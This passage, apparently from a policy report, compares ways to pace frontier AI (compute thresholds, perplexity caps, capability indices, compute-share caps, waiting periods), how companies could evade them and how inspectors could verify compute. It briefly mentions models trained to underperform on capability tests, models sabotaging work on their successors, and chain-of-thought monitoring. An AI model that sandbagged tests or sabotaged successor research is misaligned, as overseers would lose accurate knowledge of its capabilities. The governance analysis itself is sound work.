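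Case-by-case review avoids this problem when assessors test the model itself. But if they use compute to decide which models to look at, they can still be slow to notice that small runs now produce dangerous models.

### When a rough measure is enough

The best defense of compute thresholds is that they only need to sort models roughly. Like Kumar and Manning, Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, and they add that a regulator can check a model's compute with outside parties such as cloud providers. Tests of the model would then determine which safeguards it needs. *Beyond Training* reaches a similar view two years later, although it argues that compute thresholds can't govern what happens after training.

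Drift matters less for a filter because all developers benefit from better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold difference in compute is worth about two years of research. So if two models come out in the same month and one used ten times as much compute, the larger is probably stronger unless its developer is about two years behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same difference is worth only one year. Comparisons across time are less reliable, and a threshold that stays fixed for years depends on them.

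Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that large pretraining runs kept the field small enough for regulators to know which companies to watch. Caputo worries that if companies can reach the frontier in other ways, more will do so, the filter will miss some of them, and a general sense of which models matter will no longer be enough.

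Missing a strong model matters less if the regulator can correct the mistake. The European Commission can designate a strong model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, but California's law has no such procedure.

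## Would another yardstick work better than total compute?

A limit on FLOP doesn't account for better methods, so AI companies and researchers have proposed limiting other things. Some are more closely tied to what a model can do, and others to the research that improves it.

| Yardstick | What it counts | How it acts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | how well a model predicts text after pretraining | a level that rises in stages | ignores later training |
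| Index of test scores | combined results on many benchmarks | a level or a yearly growth limit | needs a finished model, and tests wear out |
| Share of compute | the part of a company's compute that improves capabilities | a one-time delay | rises with the company's total |
| Waiting period | days before a new model may help build the next | a speed limit | doesn't limit the size of each step |
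| Company size | yearly spending on research or compute | a trigger for other duties | spending is a rough guide to danger |

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly harness it.

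Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99 ≈ 2.7). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 equally likely tokens, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

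Companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Companies would then agree on the next limit. Each limit would stay fixed until the next step, and somebody would have to judge whether that step was justified. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gives neither the first limit nor a start date.

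Perplexity has one big advantage over FLOP. If a company makes pretraining three times as efficient, it can build a better model under a FLOP limit, whereas a perplexity limit would make it stop at the same score after using a third of the compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

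#### The difficulties Pachocki names

Pachocki lists four problems. The hardest to avoid is that perplexity doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, which was far more capable.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan made the same objection on 4 December. He pointed out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both score about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. He argued that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

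In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. He found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if a cap leaves companies with no other way to improve.

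Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way, and a model that uses more tokens tends to score better on each of them. Suppose company A splits a passage into 250 tokens and averages 0.80 per token, where lower is better, while company B splits it into 320 tokens and averages 0.65. B has the better score per token, but its total over the passage is 208 against A's 200, so A predicted the passage better.

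Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit would stop Anthropic first. People at OpenAI quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and could easily adjust for the difference. The size of the adjustment matters, though, because *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models and found that tokenization could change measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, that would be about 0.2, nearly as much as the whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

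Companies also test on different text. OpenAI uses its own internal code, and Kaplan said the companies' scales can't be compared because each measures on its own codebase. An outside body could solve both problems by testing every model on the same text and dividing by the number of characters. It would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would get an artificially good score.

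The other two problems make it hard to decide where to set the limit. A perplexity score doesn't show what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. And no one knows the lowest score a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable.

#### The AI Futures Project's reply

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project on 2 December in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They aren't very worried about where to set the limit because they think companies should slow down now anyway. They also expect that a reasonable third party could make a shared test set.

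They worry more about post-training, the training that follows pretraining. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

They add two objections of their own. Unless the cap also covers research into algorithms, companies will discover better methods that they can't yet use, and those methods could leak or speed up progress once the cap ends. The measure is also open to manipulation. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but might find it hard to tell whether a new training objective or tokenizer was meant to manipulate the measure.

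Even so, they support the proposal if a third party adjudicates it. They think companies could improve a flawed standard over time, but they prefer limits on research itself. Their argument is strongest if companies would otherwise adopt nothing. Ivanov's estimate suggests that much of the progress would continue if a perplexity cap replaced a limit on research compute.

### An index of test scores

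An index that combines many benchmarks would include the gains from post-training. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and GPT-5.2 about 152 in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

A regulator could forbid models above a certain score on the index or limit how many points the frontier may gain in a year. The second option would set a numerical value for the limit on capability growth that OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023. The AI Futures Project suggested two milder uses in August 2026. Governments could tighten their limits on research compute if the index rose too fast, or let companies use only models below a certain score for AI research.

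Measurement error would be a problem for a growth limit. Gemini 3 Pro's score could plausibly be anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2's from 149 to 157. If the rule allowed ten points a year, the uncertainty about a single model's score would cover most of a year's allowance. Scores also depend on how long a model works on each question, so a rule would have to specify the effort setting. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 at a very high setting.

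Benchmarks become less useful as models master them, so a capability index needs a way to replace them. Statistical offices face a similar problem when they measure consumer prices. They track the cost of a basket of goods, weight each item by how much households spend on it, and replace goods that people stop buying. The managers of a capability index could do the same with a basket of tests. When they changed the basket, they would test the same model on the old and new versions. If it scored 150 on the old basket and 60 on the new one, they would multiply later scores on the new basket by 2.5, so a score of 66 would count as 165.

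A price index can use household spending to decide how much bread should count compared with rent, but nothing similar shows how much mathematics should count compared with virology in a capability index. The index could therefore rise because models got better at something harmless, or stay flat while they acquired a dangerous skill. Replacing a test would also raise the question of whether an old limit still means the same thing, as happened when the Fed redefined M1.

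Like any limit on capability, an index also applies only once there is a model to test, and by then someone could steal or misuse that model. Testing during training would give some warning. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect this by training the model further on research tasks.

### A cap on the share of compute

The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose doesn't depend on measuring the model. On the proposal's website, they define capabilities compute broadly to include experiments on algorithms, data generation, training and the AI systems that help with any of these. Safety research counts if it also makes models more capable, as does customer use that the company later trains on.

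Their site illustrates the change with an invented company and a cap of 20%.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

#### Why the delay happens only once

A capped share still lets capabilities compute grow as fast as the company's total. For example, if a company starts with 100 units of compute and quadruples its total every year, its capabilities compute can also quadruple every year.

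| Year | Total compute | Capabilities compute at 64% | Capabilities compute at 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 |
| 1 | 400 | 256 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,024 | 240 |

The cap cuts a company's capabilities compute once, to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and growth then continues at the old rate. By year 2, the company uses nearly four times as much compute on capabilities as it did before the cap. It could also raise its limit by buying chips for customers, since every 85 would let it use 15 more for capabilities.

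Larsen and Dean put the delay at roughly a year, though they aren't very confident in any one detail of their proposal. Its length depends on how fast the company's compute grows and how much of that compute went to capabilities before the cap. If total compute grows 2.6× a year, as the world's capacity recently did, the company needs about a year and a half to get back to 64 units. If it had been using only 30% of its compute for capabilities before the cap, it needs six months at fourfold growth. The effect on AI progress could be larger than these figures, because fewer experiments would also mean fewer new methods.

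#### The August version

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would instead set minimum shares of compute for uses other than advancing capabilities. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving up to 5% for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the rules were working.

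Safety and capabilities research are often mixed, and publication spares auditors from separating them. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. The project would therefore let auditors approve some redactions.

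To model the effect, the project assumed that the rule would start when AI could fully automate software engineering, and that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, for a total of 10%. A company going from 64% to 10% would lose about 16 months of fourfold annual growth, compared with about 13 months under the November cap.

Minimum shares are harder to comply with than a cap. In the November example, 7% of compute is idle, so a company couldn't devote 95% to the required uses unless the rule counted only compute in use. A new company with no customers couldn't meet the 70% minimum, but a 15% cap would let it do a little capabilities research.

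### A waiting period

A waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each AI model helps to build a better one. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before companies could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested that companies use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.

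#### How a wait limits speed

During the wait, the company's research continues with an older model. How much this matters depends on how fast the models are improving. Suppose research goes faster in proportion to the capability of the best model the company may use, and capability would double every D0 days without a wait. With a wait of w days, the company always works with a model that is w days out of date. If capability doubles every D days, that model is weaker by a factor of 2^(w/D), and research is slower by the same factor, so

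D = D0 × 2^(w/D)

The table gives the new doubling time for a company with slow progress and one with fast progress.

| Wait | 180 days without a wait | 30 days without a wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 189 days | 39 days |
| 60 days | 218 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 235 days | 72 days |
| 270 days | 322 days | 129 days |

A 60-day wait cuts the speed of slow progress by about 20% and that of fast progress by half. The formula has no capability threshold, so nobody has to decide in advance how capable is too capable, but it also never stops progress. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in this design, since people who doubt that AI will speed up its own research would expect the rule to impose little burden.

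The wait also gives the public access to a new model before the company uses it for research, and delays when a model could sabotage work on its successor. The project expects progress to be faster than under minimum compute shares while AI is weak and slower once AI is strong, when the project thinks extra time is most valuable.

#### Fourteen days, ninety days or nine months

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

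The law might cover much less, because Amodei's wording applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company that improved its models in many small steps could argue that none of them qualified. A single large step, though, would face the same wait as a modest one.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar result for superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had earlier argued could greatly reduce the risk.

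Parekh reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's modelling gives a median delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company continues its research during the pause and can use what it learns in the later run. He thinks the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, and that it is useful practice for a longer one.

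### Rules triggered by the size of the company

All of these limits need a rule for which companies they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. A developer could be covered once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, reaches a set amount. They compare this with finance and insurance, where US law regulates the company because its risky products change quickly.

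Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also list questions that regulators would have to answer to count training compute. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the compute used to run it count as training? If a regulated model finds a better design, does the rule cover a small model built on that design? States could answer differently, so one model might be regulated in California and not in New York.

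A company-based trigger avoids these questions because it covers a company whatever the size of its next model. The rules can then address company practices, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected five to ten American firms to be at the frontier, far fewer than the number of models above 10^25 FLOP.

The revenue test in the three state laws is already a partial trigger of this kind, and a test of research spending would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales. But legislators would have to define AI research narrowly enough to exclude work on recommendation systems or self-driving cars, and a company that built a dangerous model cheaply could stay below the spending threshold.

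A fixed spending threshold would also become outdated, mainly because spending grows. If spending on chips keeps growing about 2.5× a year, a company that spends $200 million today would pass a $1 billion trigger in less than two years. Better methods would matter less than they do for a FLOP threshold, because a company that gets more from each FLOP usually has good reason to keep spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose the trigger only to decide whom the rules apply to, and leave the rules themselves open. A company above the trigger could still train a model of any size unless legislators added one of the other limits.

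## How could each design be evaded, and what can inspectors check?

Companies have an incentive to underreport their compute under a fixed threshold and to overreport their starting-year compute under a growth cap. A discretionary review may not rely on a compute figure, so a company would instead try to influence what the reviewer sees and thinks.

### Just under the line

The easiest way to avoid a fixed threshold is to stop just short of it. Economists call this bunching, because firms or taxpayers cluster below the line. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can train with just under 10^26 and owe California no transparency report for that model. Lawmakers want this result if the threshold is a ceiling on compute, but if it triggers oversight, some models escape scrutiny despite being nearly as capable as those just above it. Loose measurement makes bunching easier. The EU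 accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer could estimate a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold and within the tolerance.

Regulators can make bunching just below a threshold less worthwhile by imposing lighter duties at a lower one. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, for example, requires approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 FLOP and bans them from 10^24. Lawmakers can also attach duties to the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, so that it can't avoid those duties by trimming one run.

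A company could also split a large run into several smaller ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this with structuring, in which money launderers break up a large sum so that no single payment triggers a report. A cloud provider can spot a split run fairly easily within its own data centers, because it sees all of a customer's work there. If the customer uses several providers, each sees only a part.

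Regulators can counter the splitting of training runs by adding up related runs. California's count already includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't reset it by calling the second half of training a new run. When the work is spread over several providers, someone has to collect all their reports. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP and every provider had to report any customer that used more than a tenth of that, a developer would need at least ten providers to reach the ceiling unnoticed. *Governing Through the Cloud* likewise predicts that a well-chosen threshold would force an evader to use more than ten, and still more as training runs grow. Provider reports do little to catch evasion by Google, which trains on its own chips in its own data centers.

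Deciding which runs are related is harder than adding up their compute. If each model's count includes the compute used for the model it was built from, a developer that updates a model ten times, using 10^25 FLOP each time, adds 10^26 FLOP to the count even if no single update was remarkable. A trigger would then require some paperwork, while a ceiling would eventually force the developer to stop improving the model or start again from scratch.

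Companies can also move work into stages that the count leaves out, such as training a teacher model. Counting more stages helps, but if the count includes compute for safety training, a developer close to a ceiling has a reason to skip that training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear accounting creates loopholes and also want standards that don't discourage companies from reducing risks.

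### Chips built to fit a number

Nvidia's chips for China are the best-documented case of a company designing products to stay under a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for sale in China, which computed quickly but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the second limit.

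A year later, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the agency would drop the limit on links and add one on "performance density", which is speed relative to the chip's area. *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose the speed limit is 4,800 points and a manufacturer replaces a 5,000-point chip with two half-size chips of 2,500 points each. Both pass the speed test, but their speed per square millimetre hasn't changed, so they fail the density test. Officials said the new limit would catch the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

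BIS also dealt with bunching by requiring exporters to notify it before selling certain chips just below the limits. It gave itself 25 days to decide whether a sale needed a license.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, which is useful for running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). In August BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

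| Date | What the government did | What it meant for Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | limited speed and links together | made the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | dropped the limit on links, added density | A800 and H800 restricted, H20 allowed |
| April 2025 | required a license for the H20 | $4.5 billion charge |
| August 2025 | approved the H20 for 15% of proceeds | could sell again |
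| January 2026 | opened case-by-case review up to the H200's level | could apply to sell a faster chip |

In the last step, the government set the limits to fit existing products. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within its limits. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that only these two fell under both the new rule and a related 25% tariff. A company can't easily design a new chip to fit, because eligible chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exporters must explain any change in specifications. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026.

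BIS took about a year to respond to the first redesign and another year and a half to restrict the H20. The limits still had some effect, because Nvidia had to make its chips worse to meet them. The Asia Society concludes that fixed technical thresholds quickly become outdated as the market changes, and suggests that the government update them regularly with standing technical advice. A compute threshold that only a legislature can change would give companies much longer to exploit each gap.

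### Renting chips abroad

Limits on shipments don't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to close that route, effective on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

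The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, that many chips would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP and about ten months to perform 10^25.

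The rule counts "linked data centers" that share resources as one system, so a customer can't get under the threshold by dividing its work among networked sites. It also covers a change of use after the sale. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or face "future export restrictions".

The sum does not include unconnected sites. But chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so this gap is probably more useful for running models than for training them. The rule also applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so its effect depends heavily on how carefully sellers check their customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from IST, a security think tank, describes restricting remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how much compute companies accumulate and use.

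### Inflating the base of a growth cap

Under a growth cap, a company benefits from overreporting its compute in the base year and underreporting it afterwards. Suppose growth is capped at 58% a year and a company that used 100 units in the base year reports 158. Every later limit would then equal the correct limit for the following year, so one false report would put the company permanently a year ahead. Even overstating base-year compute by 30%, the full tolerance the EU allows, would gain it about seven months.

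To prevent a company from inflating its base year under a growth-rate cap, regulators should choose a year that is already over and have an auditor check it, using the same counting method as for later years. Older records are especially useful because a company that reported its compute before anyone proposed a cap had no reason to exaggerate it. If the company was reporting under a threshold law, it had a reason to understate it. Auditors can also check the figures against cloud bills and chip invoices.

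BIS already administers a limit that depends on a reported base. Under the January 2026 rule, a company may ship to China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers. Each 100 units it adds to its American total would therefore let it export 50 more. The exporter must provide the American figure with its application, and BIS says it will routinely check the certifications.

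Companies can also raise their base without misreporting anything, by training a large model early. BIS faced the same problem with stockpiling. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it told companies that had wanted more time to prepare for the 2022 controls that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. Setting the base from a past date solves this problem too, because nobody can train early for a date that has passed. But if each limit is calculated from the previous year's figure, companies will still use compute they don't need to keep the next limit from falling.

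If a cap gives newcomers a starting allowance, an existing company could found several new ones and collect an allowance for each. Lawmakers can prevent this by treating companies under common control as one. California's revenue test already includes affiliates' revenue, and US export rules take the ultimate parent company into account.

### Shaping the evidence under review

A company under discretionary review has no threshold to stay below, but it usually knows much more about its models than the reviewer does. Without lying, it can choose which tests to run, which results to present first and which staff the reviewer meets. The best defense is for the reviewer to choose what to examine. The January 2026 chip rule allows this on a small scale. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before export. The laboratory may pick the sample itself and can't have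 a financial interest in any party to the sale. A reviewer could likewise draw transcripts or research projects at random from an AI company's complete records.

Sampling does not address lobbying, another risk that export licensing illustrates. The Congressional Research Service cites a Financial Times report that the license for Nvidia's chips came after its chief executive met President Trump. It also notes that BIS reportedly held back new controls during tariff talks with China, and that it lifted license requirements for chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. Some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for concessions or revenue. The bargains may have been good, but a company or foreign government could see that the outcome depended on more than the technical evidence.

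A public record of the reviewer's meetings with companies would make lobbying easier to see, though officials could still give in to it.

### What an inspector must know

The designs also differ in how much an inspector has to find out.

| Rule | What the inspector must establish | Main evidence | What is easiest to hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling on single runs | the size of each large run, and which runs belong together | developers' logs, cloud providers' records | parts of a run at other providers |
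| Growth cap on a company | the base year and every later total, counted the same way | audited accounts, chip purchases, logs | rented chips and affiliates |
| Cap on the world's stock | the number and location of nearly all AI chips | manufacturers' sales, customs records, site inspections | smuggled chips |
| Discretionary review | whether the company's safety argument is sound | tests, internal documents, interviews | results the company never shares |

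The first three rows of the table concern physical things that someone can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that outsiders could verify the amount, location and use of compute now or in the near future, but that methods for understanding a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything to another party. An inspector who only reviews arguments is therefore the least able to confirm findings, despite having the fewest things to find.

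An inspector can confirm from a company's logs that a run used 9 × 10^26 FLOP and still miss a second run elsewhere. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off has this problem. Before approving a training run, for example, an authority needs to know that no unapproved run is under way on chips it can't see. Similarly, a company could evade a waiting period by running the restricted model on hidden chips.

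### Verified compute disclosures

Lifland's remedy is regular, audited reporting of compute use, which Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would rely on. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see does what the company claims, and that the company uses no other compute.

Under the system Larsen and Dean describe, the company logs every job with the chips it used, the hours, who started it and what code or data it involved. Software and staff convert usage on different chips into a common unit, then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities. Projects that used more compute are more likely to be sampled.

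Larsen and Dean admit that this basic method isn't good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about compute missing from a company's logs and capabilities work labeled as something else. Both can happen without an explicit lie, for example when a manager resolves every unclear case in the company's favor. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, "even under significant adversarial pressure".

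How good that is depends on whether the 6% is a share of the company's total compute or of the figure it reports. If it is a share of total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, which is 40% over a cap of 15%. With total compute growing fourfold a year, that excess is worth about three months of growth. If it is a share of the reported figure, the true share is below 16%. Either would be far better than Epoch AI's outside estimates. But the 6% comes from an argument about what auditing could achieve, and an actual audit of a company under pressure might do worse.

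Some checks would depend on software that can tell training from other uses. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think providers could detect split runs, but their method depends on recognizing what each machine is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) proposes a way to do this. It describes a program that learned to recognize training from more than 1,400 records of the signals that chips give off as they work. Of the study's 93 training jobs, 59 were disguised as something else. Another method the paper mentions recognized inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but with an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%.

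Even an accurate program can produce many false alarms. If it is right 90% of the time and checks 10,000 machines that are all really serving customers, it will wrongly flag 1,000 of them. Inspectors would have to use the program to decide where to look, and find the proof in the logs.

### Tracking chips at home and abroad

A government's task is easiest within its own borders, where it can demand records, question staff, protect whistleblowers and take a company to court. The main problem is that a company can move work abroad. The UN board points out that developers can avoid checks based on chip location by renting data centers in another jurisdiction. It describes a system in which cloud providers, before renting a developer a large amount of compute, would confirm that the developer had notified its government. This would work only if the countries with large data centers all took part.

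Enforcing an international agreement starts with finding the chips. Under the draft treaty, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, short-notice inspections and tips from insiders to find existing chips. Tracking new chips should be easier, because few companies make them. Monitors would start by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

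Inspectors have to search for chips very thoroughly. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors find 99% of them. The missing 100,000, if gathered in one place, could perform a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, about 10^27 FLOP, in nearly eight months at half their peak speed. Gathering them would be the hard part, because a data center that large draws a great deal of power and is difficult to hide. Smaller hidden clusters are more likely, and they matter more under the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP than under a ceiling of 10^27.

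Rival countries also need a way to check each other without revealing commercial or military secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the data that passes between the chips, then repeating some of the computations in an environment both sides trust. The inspectors would receive only a report in a format agreed beforehand. Building the checks into the chips would be neater, but the UN board found that expert estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

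The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare without waiting for a treaty. It wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data center, and intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's compute without its help. Such monitoring would make it less risky to rely on inspectors, whom the other country could expel.

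### The cost of finding out late

Inspectors will usually discover a breach some time after it starts. If hidden compute begins at the legal limit and doubles every six months, which is roughly how fast the compute used in frontier training has grown over the past decade according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the size of the breach after d months is

hidden compute ÷ limit = 2^(d/6)

| Delay before detection | Hidden compute compared with the limit |
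| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 2 years | 16 times |

A one-year delay therefore lets a hidden project reach four times the original compute limit. If methods also improve threefold in that year, its effective compute is twelve times what the limit originally allowed. Under a growth cap of 58% a year, the limit also rises, so the project's compute is about 2.5 times the new limit, not counting the improvement in methods.

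The six-month assumption is probably pessimistic for a project that must buy its chips secretly, but too optimistic for a company that diverts some of its large existing stock of chips, because that breach can be large on the first day.

Delay does less damage if inspectors look for small amounts of compute. At this pace, a project needs about 20 months to grow from a tenth of the limit to the full limit, so inspectors who can detect it at the start have that long to act. Frequent reports also help, because hidden compute that auditors notice in one fortnightly disclosure would grow only about 5% by the next.

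### Who could punish a breach?

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If a secret training run is worth $2 billion to a company and inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, though it punishes failures to report and the state has no compute ceiling to enforce. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach $8 billion only for a company with revenue above $267 billion. Better inspection would allow much smaller fines. If inspectors caught four breaches in five, the fine would have to exceed only $2.5 billion.

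Governments have stronger penalties than fines. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, and regulators could require cloud providers to refuse service to a company that breaks the rules. Larsen and Dean propose that companies put their compute disclosures first into the safety frameworks that California requires and then into their financial reports, where a false statement carries real liability. They expect that liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully, though it wouldn't expose a conspiracy that the leadership knows nothing about.

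Chip restrictions may be the most powerful penalty. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with export rules, is 1,500 times New York's maximum fine. An AI company that lost access to new chips for a year would fall behind its competitors, which would hurt it more than any plausible fine.

The United States can use that penalty against many foreign companies because it controls much of the technology for making chips. *Keep the Future Human* proposes using it in a treaty, with member countries restricting high-end hardware for countries that don't join. The limits would have legal force in each member country, so national courts would handle ordinary violations.

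The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues adds sanctions and visa bans, and lets the coalition disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Those measures could work against a small country that hosts a secret data center. But if the United States or China broke the agreement, no higher authority could punish it. The other country could impose sanctions, attack the data center or resume its own large training runs, and any of these could end the treaty.

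## Does a limit store up a sudden jump?

If a compute treaty collapsed, each country could restart its large training runs with all the chips it had gathered in the meantime. Critics of limits argue that AI progress could then be more abrupt than it would have been without any limits. They use the term "overhang" for the chips, methods or models that a limit leaves unused.

### What the argument assumes

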